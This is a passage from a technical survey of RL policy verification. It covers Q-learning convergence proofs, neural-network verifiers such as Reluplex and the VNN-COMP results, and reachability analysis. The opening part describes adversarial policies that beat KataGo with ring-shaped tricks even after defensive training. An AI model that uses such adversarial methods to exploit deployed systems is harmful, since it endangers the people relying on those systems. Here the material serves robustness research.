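- **Training on the known attack.** KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The new version never lost to the original adversary. After further training, with 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of its games with a slight variant of the same trick. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91%.
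- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** For nine rounds, the researchers trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one won up to 90% of its games against it. A fresh adversary that had not taken part in the rounds won 81%, after training with less than 5% of the program's computing power.
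- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. The researchers built a professional-level program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The ring attack beat this program too.

The defences had some effect. The defended programs were harder to beat when they had more time to search ahead, and the last adversary's success rate fell to 42% at the longest search tested. But the variants that beat them look almost the same to a human player, so the programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with its own blind spots.

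How much this matters for other systems depends on who or what produces their inputs. A gearbox has no opponent steering it towards its worst state, so the probability of reaching that state matters a lot, and adaptive stress testing is the more relevant search. A policy that has to deal with attackers, or with people who profit from its mistakes, faces opponents who may seek out its failures, as KataGo does. For such systems, Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the computing power needed to train a successful adversary. Testers can measure this, unlike the share of all Go positions tested, but the result is only an upper limit because a better method of attack may need less.

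## Proving that the learning algorithm converges

Tests can check policies that already exist, while a mathematical proof about the learning algorithm can also cover policies it has not produced yet, as long as the training data meet the proof's conditions. Researchers usually try to prove that the algorithm converges, meaning that its estimates approach the correct values as training continues. Requirements R7 and R8 for NASA's gearbox controller concern convergence and its speed.

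### The theorem for Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and a proof that it converges followed in 1992. Chevallier (2024), in *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, outlines that proof and a simpler one by Jaakkola. Both concern an environment with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a learner that keeps its Q values in a table. Let Q\*(s, a) be the Q value under the best possible policy. With probability 1, every entry in the table converges to Q\*(s, a) under these conditions:

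- Every reward lies between two fixed limits.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates α that the learner uses on successive tries add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … satisfy the last condition. The rates 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … shrink too fast, because their sum is finite. A learner that used them to estimate a fixed number would keep half of its initial error forever, even if every observation were exact. A constant rate also fails the condition, because the sum of its squares is infinite, and each new observation keeps disturbing the estimate. The can-collecting robot used a constant rate of 0.1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

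The proof rests on an operation T, named after Richard Bellman, that turns one table of Q values into another:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose every entry of Q is within 10 of the correct value and γ is 0.9. The entries of TQ are then within 9 of the correct values, because the reward is exact and the errors enter only through the discounted values of the next states. After 44 applications of T, the largest error is below 0.1. A designer who knows P can apply T repeatedly, which is a form of dynamic programming called value iteration.

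Q-learning does not have access to P, so it uses only one observed outcome at a time. Suppose a search on low charge flattens the robot's battery with probability 0.3, for a reward of −3, and otherwise finds one can and leaves the charge low. With the values used earlier, the fresh estimate is 0.6 if the battery goes flat, as before, and 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8 if the robot finds a can. The average is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.8 = 2.14, which is the entry that T would produce. Each update is therefore a small step towards TQ plus an error that averages zero.

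It remains to show that these errors die out. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, does this by tracking a number z that behaves like the squared distance between the table and Q\*. Leaving out some constants, one step gives

expected new z ≤ (1 − α) z + C α²

where C depends on the size of the random errors. The first term shrinks the distance and the second adds noise. With α fixed at 0.1, this bound stops falling at z = 0.1C. With rates that satisfy the conditions, a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund shows that z tends to zero with probability 1.

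### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Published convergence proofs have contained serious mistakes. Zhang lists a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum withdraws a main result, another whose central proof later researchers rejected, and a textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Some researchers have therefore rewritten the proofs for interactive theorem provers such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules.

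The earlier formal proofs assume a known environment model, so the algorithms don't learn from experience. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, used Coq to prove that value iteration converges to the optimal values in any finite Markov decision process. They also proved that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the actions that score best, never makes the policy worse. Their paper also says that policy iteration must end, but Chevallier found no proof of this in their Coq files and supplied one in Isabelle. Chevallier also found a small gap in a standard textbook proof that an optimal policy exists.

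In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) used Isabelle to prove definitions of value iteration, policy iteration and two faster variants correct, and then to generate code from them. The code uses exact fractions, which grow longer with every iteration. The exact version of value iteration solved 24 of 47 planning problems within the time and memory limits. A version with rounded arithmetic solved 41, but its results are not guaranteed to be correct because rounding errors can accumulate.

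A fast, unverified program does all the iterations except the last, which recovers most of the lost speed. The verified program then applies T once, exactly. If this step changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ)/2γ, the policy is within ε of optimal. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the largest permitted change is about 0.0013. Together, the two programs solved 40 of the 47 problems. The check works however the values were produced, so an engineer with an exact environment model could apply it to a table from Q-learning without needing a convergence theorem.

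Without a model of the environment, the proof has to deal with random samples. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun, 2022) uses Coq to prove a general theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky about estimates gradually corrected by noisy observations. Chevallier proved the same theorem in Isabelle and defined Q-learning there, but did not prove that it converges, describing the remaining work as "very close".

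Zhang disagrees about how close it was. Chevallier's definition bases the learning rate on a single count that increases at every step, whichever entry the learner updates. Suppose the rate at step t is 1/t and the learner tries some action only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It tries the action infinitely often, but those rates add up to only about 1.64, so the entry may never reach its correct value. A proof has to show that such gaps have probability zero.

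Zhang's Lean proof does this, and is the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges. Its conditions are narrower than those of the pen-and-paper theorem:

- The learner follows one fixed policy while it collects data.
- Under that policy, every combination of state and action can eventually lead to every other, and the returns to a combination don't all follow a fixed cycle.
- The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

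The last condition comes from the method of proof, and a pen-and-paper proof already covers ν = 1. The first condition matters more because it excludes both the robot and the gearbox from the Lean theorem. Both use the ε-greedy rule, which changes their behaviour whenever the ranking of the Q values changes. Zhang expects that covering policies that change during learning, and methods that adjust a policy directly, will require major additions to the framework.

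Such proofs are becoming easier to produce. Zhang learned Lean from scratch and finished in three months of part-time work with help from chatbots, although a single formula about conditional expectations took around 1,000 lines. In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models could not have done the project alone. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes a fully automated system of language-model agents that takes a published optimisation algorithm with its convergence proof and builds a Lean version, including any background theory that Lean's libraries lack.

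### How long convergence takes

A convergence theorem describes the limit of infinite training, and learning rates that satisfy its conditions can make learning extremely slow. For example, in an environment with one state, one action and a reward that is always 0, the correct value is 0. If the learner's first estimate is 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.1α, where α is the learning rate.

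| Learning rates | Updates until the estimate falls to 10 |
|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | about 5 billion |
| 1/(t + 2)^0.8 | about 6,000 |
| Always 0.1 | 230 |

The first two sequences satisfy the theorem and the third doesn't. The constant rate does well here because there is no noise, but in a noisy environment its estimate would never settle. R8 therefore requires something that R7 doesn't provide. Zhang expects bounds on the speed of convergence to be straightforward to add to the Lean proof, but hasn't added them.

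### Divergence without a table

Because an update to shared weights shifts many estimates at once, the estimates can grow without limit when a formula replaces the table. The standard example uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of each state under a given policy. Suppose the learner describes each state by a number x(s) and estimates its value as x(s) × w, with a single weight w. The update is

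w ← w + α [ r + γ x(s′) w − x(s) w ] x(s)

Suppose a learner estimates the value of each state as w × x, where x is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Every reward is 0, so the correct weight w is 0. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, an update on a move from state 1 to state 2 changes the weight to w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w. When w is positive, the update raises the estimate for state 1 towards its target of 1.8w, but it also raises the estimate for state 2, which moves the target further away. If the learner trains only on this move, a weight that starts at 1 passes 2,000 within 100 updates.

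An update on a move back from state 2 to state 1 multiplies w by 0.78. A learner that alternates between the two moves multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.78 ≈ 0.84 on each round trip, and converges. So whether training converges depends on how often each move appears in the data. Zhang also proved in Lean that linear TD learning converges when the data come from running the policy being evaluated. Q-learning generally doesn't meet this condition, because it estimates the value of the best policy while following another one. Neither Lean theorem covers neural networks, so neither applies to the deep Q-networks that have largely replaced tables.

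### From the theorem to the code

Zhang's theorems are about mathematical definitions that use exact real numbers, and Lean labels the linear TD update "noncomputable", so nobody could run it on a robot. *TorchLean* (2026) brings Lean closer to practical machine learning by defining Markov decision processes and the Bellman operator alongside neural networks. But Lean's proofs don't cover the code that adjusts the weights, stores past experience and runs external simulators.

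*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compares programs that supposedly implement the same algorithms, including the deep Q-network and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy directly. The programs behaved too differently for researchers to substitute one for another. Even among the PPO programs that performed well, scores differed significantly in nine games. Evidence about an algorithm is therefore weak evidence about a particular program, and an engineer needs to record which implementation and version trained the policy.

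Verification tools can also stop before their calculations have converged. Probabilistic model checkers often use value iteration to calculate the chance of reaching a bad state, and stop when the result barely changes between iterations. Suppose an engine has a one in ten million chance of failing at each step, and the program stops once a change is below one in a million. The estimate starts at 0 and rises to 0.0000001, and the program stops there, although the true probability of failure over unlimited time is 1.

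Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) removed this fault in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* by calculating a lower and an upper bound and stopping only when the two are close. Their method always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and they proved it correct in Isabelle down to low-level code. The verified program was about as fast as existing tools. The method requires a known model, so the proof covers the code of a model checker but not that of a learning algorithm.

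Even with correct code, convergence guarantees a violation if the highest-scoring policy breaks a rule, as in the earlier gearbox example.

### Measuring progress at run time

Van Wesel and Goodloe proposed using high recent rewards as a rough run-time sign of progress. Such rewards show that the policy does well in the states it has been visiting, but not whether a much better policy exists. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho built on this proposal by using the structure of the Markov decision process. They designed monitors for the uncertainty in each state's estimated value, the distance from the best policy, and the time learning will take.

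The monitor measures the distance by dividing the estimated value of the current policy by that of the best policy it can find. A policy chosen because it scored well in some data tends to look better in those data than it is, so the monitor searches for the best policy in 5% of the records and evaluates it on the other 95%. If the current policy is worth between 5.5 and 6.5 in some state, and the best one found is worth between 7.5 and 8.5, the ratio lies between 5.5/8.5 ≈ 65% and 6.5/7.5 ≈ 87%. In the police-patrol example, the ratio had to have a lower bound of at least 50% and an upper bound of at least 70% in every state. But if 5% of the records are too few to reveal a good policy, the monitor compares the current policy with a mediocre one, which makes the current policy look closer to optimal than it is.

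The third monitor predicts how long the learner will need to evaluate a new policy. If it could update every state at once, the change from one update to the next would shrink each time by a factor of at least

1 − α(1 − γ)

In the patrol example α is 0.75 and γ is 0.5, so the factor is 0.625. Rewards range from 0 to 3, so the first change is at most 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. Reducing the change to below 0.05 takes log(6/0.05)/log(1/0.625) ≈ 10.2 updates. The learner updates one state at a time, and the fixed patrol schedule returns to each of its states every six steps, so the predicted number of steps is 10.2 × 6, rounded up to 62, compared with about 30 in the simulation.

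The predicted number of steps grows quickly for harder problems. A hypothetical controller could have α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, rewards from 0 to 1, and a rarest relevant action that comes up once in 10,000 steps. The same calculation then gives about 7,600 updates and 76 million steps, or 88 days at ten decisions a second. The formula also assumes that rewards have no randomness. It further assumes that visiting each state a certain number of times is as good as updating all the states together that many times, which Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho call a rough assumption.

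All three monitors need a finite list of states and actions. The first two must also store every past step and repeat the calculation as the record grows. The gearbox's table is small enough for them. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho leave deep reinforcement learning, with its continuous states and actions, to future work.

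## Proving properties of single decisions

After training, engineers can examine the finished network without considering the learning algorithm. Single decisions are the natural place to start because checking them requires no model of the environment. The inputs usually vary continuously, so a verifier checks whole regions of them at once.

### Inputs, unsafe outputs and counterexamples

A verification problem consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The question is:

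does any x in X give f(x) in Y?

If some input x in X violates the property, x is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If none does, the property holds for every input in X, including untested ones.

Amir and colleagues checked collision properties for their wheeled robot. In one of them, X contains the inputs where the front sensor detects an obstacle too close to drive towards, the other sensors show room to turn, and the robot has not reached its target. Each condition is an upper or lower limit on one of the nine inputs, so X is a nine-dimensional box. The network scores each action, and Y contains the outputs in which "forward" scores highest.

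Robustness has the same form, where X is the neighbourhood of some state and Y is the set of outputs that rank a different action first. Marzari and colleagues point out that robustness and safety can coincide for a policy. If turning is the only safe action in a state, proving that small sensor errors never change the decision to turn also proves safety in that neighbourhood.

Someone has to choose X, the region of states that the verifier checks. Dangerous states go unexamined if the region is too small, but if it is too large, the verifier may return a counterexample that could never occur, such as the car in the gearbox example travelling at 30 m/s in first gear. Amir and colleagues could choose a large region because their robot has no map and may encounter any arrangement of obstacles.

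Faster programs search for counterexamples by following the network's gradient, which gives the change to the input that raises the "forward" score fastest. On the robot policies, such a search caught 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found. When the search finds nothing, engineers can't tell whether the policy is safe or the search failed.

### Constraint solving and bound propagation

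Most networks that researchers verify use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The other operations in these networks are multiplication by fixed weights and addition.

One family of verifiers writes X, Y and every node of the network as constraints (equations and inequalities). A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy them all. For each ReLU, either z is at least 0 and the output equals z, or z is at most 0 and the output is 0. Any solution is a counterexample, and showing that there is no solution proves the property. Landers and Doryab describe these methods as exact but inefficient.

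The other family, bound propagation, pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. This produces an over-approximation, a set R that contains every output the network can produce from X and usually some that it can't. If R and the unsafe set Y don't overlap, the property holds. If all of R lies inside Y, every input in X is unsafe. If only part of R lies inside Y, the unsafe outputs in R may be ones that the network never produces, so the result is inconclusive. Bound propagation is sound, because it never proves a false property, but not complete, because it may fail to prove a true one.

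Suppose a small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and calculates a safety margin

d = 0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

An output is unsafe if d is zero or less. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 0.2, so d is never below 0.1 and the property holds.

A verifier that uses intervals doesn't find this. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the largest value of each gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is inconclusive. The bound is too low because the calculation lets both ReLUs equal 0.2 at once, although one is always zero.

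The verifier can solve this by splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 0.2, so d is at least 0.1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the same argument applies with the two ReLUs exchanged. The two cases cover all of X, which proves the property.

Another way is to bound each ReLU with a straight line. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the bounds for the two ReLUs gives

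0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The inputs cancel, which proves that d is at least 0.1 without any splitting. This works because the lines, unlike intervals, bound both ReLUs in terms of the same inputs.

| Method | Cases | Lower bound on d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | −0.1 | inconclusive |
| Intervals, range of x₁ halved | 2 | 0 | inconclusive |
| Intervals, both ranges halved | 4 | 0.1 | proved |
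| Intervals, split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 0.1 | proved |
| Straight lines | 1 | 0.1 | proved |

In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values accumulate, and splitting becomes necessary again. Many current verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They calculate bounds, discard every case the bounds prove safe, and split the remaining cases, repeating until no cases remain or they find a counterexample.

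### How the splits multiply

The sign of x₁ − x₂ determined both ReLUs in the example, so one split was enough. In general, every undecided ReLU may need its own split, and 300 undecided ReLUs can produce about 2 × 10^90 cases. Splitting the input region into boxes avoids a split for each ReLU, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

There is probably no general way to avoid this growth. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof turns a famously hard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not c" is 1 − c, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

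1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause's value is 0 if all three of its terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and Y contains only one output, the number of clauses. Some extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A counterexample then exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula, which is impossible unless P = NP.

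The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks don't normally encode logic puzzles. But proof times still grow noticeably in practice. Katz and colleagues proved robustness around one input of a 300-node network at five distances (δ). The proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. In a larger region, more nodes can be either active or inactive.

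### The ACAS Xu networks and Reluplex

That network came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers had computed the system's advice in advance by optimising a Markov decision process, and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. They worried this was too much memory for certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. The networks therefore represent a policy for a Markov decision process, but they learned it by imitating the table rather than by trial and reward.

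Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests can't rule out errors on untested inputs, so Katz and colleagues wanted proofs.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

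Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It lets some of the ReLU equations be temporarily false and repairs them one at a time, instead of splitting every ReLU into cases at the start. In one example from the paper, a network has an input x between 0 and 1, two hidden nodes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that is their sum. Reluplex checks whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1.

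1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The hidden nodes must add up to the output, so the first hidden node's output becomes 0.5.
3. That node's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU equation, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
4. The node's input equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second node's input becomes −0.5, and its output is correctly 0.

Every equation now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it goes, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to fix all the others as active or inactive.

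They checked ten properties, including these five:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time for the settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 4.6 days |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
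| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The violations of properties 2 and 8 had different causes. For property 8, the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce, and the developers planned to retrain it. For property 2, the verifier correctly found a violation, but the developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory. This meant that the specification needed changing.

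A proof may cover only a tiny part of the state space. Property 3's region X includes only states where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and on an almost exactly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying fast. By volume, this is about one part in 40 million of the full range of the five inputs. Property 7 covers the full range for its network, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

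The property is also weak, because a network satisfies it by recommending any turn, even one in the wrong direction. A network that satisfies all ten properties could still steer an aircraft into a collision over several decisions. But the proof covers every input in its region, which the 1.5 million simulated encounters could not do.

### Verification tools in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020, and ACAS Xu is now one of its easier benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The set includes property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had run out of time. Some of the improvement comes from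 hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It bounds ReLUs with straight lines, adjusts the lines' slopes to make the final bounds as tight as possible, and uses the information from each split to compute the bounds.

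SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much splitting contributes. It runs a gradient search for counterexamples, tries to prove the property with straight-line bounds, and stops if neither works. It solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, about half, without any splitting.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while many image classifiers have millions. On a benchmark of image classifiers that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems, and no other tool solved more than 33. A policy that works from camera images is more like these classifiers than like an ACAS Xu network, and attention layers make verification even harder.

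The verifiers may themselves contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every incorrect answer was a false proof. One tool had 955 incorrect results, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

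Running the network is an easy way to check a counterexample, but there is no equally quick check for the answer "proved". The organisers therefore include problems with known answers. One benchmark consists of 100 logic formulas, half with solutions and half without, which its author converted into networks using a construction like the one in the NP-completeness proof. Another contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

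Such proofs would be especially valuable for tools like Vibecheck, which came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. None of its answers counted as incorrect, but that is only evidence from testing.

### Checking policies trained by reinforcement learning

Two studies have used Marabou, an extension of Reluplex, to check policies that, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, were trained with reinforcement learning. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace and Boeing used it on Boeing's collision avoidance network. As they expected, the network always turns away from the intruder when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But they also found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance they had set.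 Cofer's slides list improving the reinforcement learning and covering the input space as open questions.

Both findings concern kinds of encounter that the engineers thought to check. A verifier covers every input in the region it is given, but engineers have to choose the regions.

In the robot study, Amir and colleagues also used Marabou to measure how cautious each policy was, because a robot that never moves forward would pass every collision check. For each policy, they looked for the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which the robot would still move forward. They searched between 0.18 and 1 metre with yes-or-no queries, each halving the range, which takes about seven queries to reach a precision of one centimetre. Of the two policies that had passed all six earlier checks, one needed twice as much clear space as the other, a difference that can help engineers choose between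 safe policies.

The best type of verifier depends partly on the network and the number of queries. In comparisons by Marzari and colleagues, many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On policies for other control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, bound propagation did better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

### Mapping the unsafe region

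A single counterexample doesn't show whether a policy fails at one isolated point or in a large part of X. Some verifiers therefore try to find every input in X that produces an unsafe output.

In the earlier example, suppose the constant in the safety margin is 0.15 instead of 0.3:

d = 0.15 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property is now false, and an ordinary verifier might return the counterexample x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4, where d = −0.05. The complete unsafe region is where x₁ and x₂ differ by at least 0.15. On a square with sides of 0.2, this region consists of two triangles in opposite corners, which together cover 6.25% of the area.

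Exact maps are much harder to produce than single answers. Marzari and colleagues describe the problem as #P-hard, the counting version of NP-hardness, which is like having to count all the solutions of a logic formula instead of finding one. An exact map may also have so many fragments that it fills the computer's memory and is hard to interpret.

Approximate maps are far cheaper. If a method can draw only squares, for example, the largest square that fits into each corner triangle covers half of it, and adding smaller squares covers more. Marzari and colleagues compare several methods on VCAS, a network for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending:

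| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

PREMAP was about 500 times as fast as the exact method but missed about 9% of the unsafe region. The last two methods are faster still because they use sampling and give only probabilistic guarantees. On a more complex task, in which an aircraft must rejoin a formation, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 78.7% of the region.

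Whether 91% is enough depends on what the map is for. Engineers deciding where to collect more training data probably don't need the other 9%. But if a monitor blocks the policy's actions only inside the mapped region, the policy can still act unsafely in that 9%. A monitor needs a map that includes every unsafe state, even if it also includes some safe ones. Methods for producing such maps exist, but Marzari and colleagues report that they don't scale well to large policies.

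These percentages also measure volume, not how often the policy enters the region in use.

### Proofs that fail in floating-point arithmetic

Most verification algorithms model networks with real-number arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. A property that holds for the mathematical network can therefore fail in the program.

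Suppose an output node adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000. The exact sum is 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing and the program outputs 0. If the program adds the two large numbers first, it outputs 1. A proof that the output is always at least 1 would be correct for real numbers, but would hold in practice only if the program added the large numbers first. Few trained networks contain such extreme values, so their rounding errors are usually much smaller and matter only when an output is very close to the unsafe set.

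The verifier can make rounding errors too. Exact fractions would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. Every 5,000 steps, their program measured the accumulated error and, if it exceeded one in a million, recalculated its equations from the original ones. They acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness". PyRAT, one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu problem in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

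Rounding has also made the competition hard to judge. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and a smallest possible safety margin of 0.00005, one tool could correctly prove that the margin is always positive, and another could submit the input with the smallest margin as a counterexample. The judges would have to accept both.

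Since 2026, the judges have run each counterexample on a fixed version of the reference software. A counterexample whose output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but only an exact violation can prove another tool wrong. Ladner and colleagues note that using a fixed version makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle borderline cases, because the reference software also rounds. An aircraft computer with a different processor could round differently.

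One way to guard against rounding errors is to prove a larger margin than the property requires. In the first version of the worked example, the property required the margin d to be above zero, and the proof showed that it is at least 0.1. Rounding errors in such a small calculation are less than a millionth, so the program also satisfies the property. For a larger network, engineers would have to calculate a limit on the rounding error for the hardware they intend to use, then prove a margin greater than that limit.

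## Proving safety over a whole run

A policy can obey a safety rule in every state and still cause a crash. Suppose a car must never accelerate within 5 metres of an obstacle, and a verifier proves that its policy never does. The car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres. If the policy starts braking only 5 metres from the wall, the car hits it at about 8.9 metres per second without having broken the rule.

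Changing the 5 metres to 25 doesn't solve the problem, because at 20 metres per second the car needs 100 metres. Whether a decision is safe depends on the speed, the brakes and what the policy does over the next few seconds. A proof therefore has to cover the policy and the environment together:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, π is the policy and f is the environment model. The closed-loop property is that no run from a given set of initial states ever enters an unsafe state.

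The obvious method, giving a verifier one copy of the network for each step, is slow. In most cases, Amir and colleagues needed hours to verify twelve decisions, which cover only 1.2 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second.

### Carrying a set of states forward

Reachability analysis replaces the copies with a set of states that it updates at every step:

1. Start with the set of all initial states.
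2. Use bound propagation to find limits on the actions the policy can choose in that set.
3. Apply the environment model to get a new set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the new set.

A hundred rounds without an overlap prove safety for a hundred steps. If a new set lies entirely inside an earlier one, the system can never leave the sets already checked, so the proof covers runs of any length.

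The sets usually contain some states the system can't reach, and this error grows. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that a network's outputs influence its next inputs, so any slack in the bounds on one decision carries over into the next.

For example, suppose a car is up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of its lane, and at each step the policy moves it back by half its offset, so the true range halves each time. A verifier that records only the range of the corrections, −0.5 to 0.5 metres, adds this to the range of positions and gets −1.5 to 1.5 metres. This range is too wide because the calculation ignores the fact that a car on the left always moves right. After ten steps the verifier's range extends 58 metres to each side, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

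A better verifier represents each correction as a function of the position, so it can calculate that the new offset is half the old one. Manganaris and colleagues describe tools that do this by replacing the network with a polynomial and a small error band.

The shape of the sets causes a further error, known as the wrapping effect. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at every step, and the verifier can store only upright boxes. Each new box has to be 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square. Splitting the initial set or using more flexible shapes reduces the error but takes more computing time. Manganaris and colleagues found in 2026 that researchers had mostly demonstrated these methods in small simulations of systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

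### Working back from a collision

Katz and colleagues proved properties of single decisions by the early ACAS Xu networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whether those networks keep two aircraft apart.

The setup makes the task easy for the networks because the sensors are perfect, the aircraft carries out every turn immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Every run starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. A run is unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

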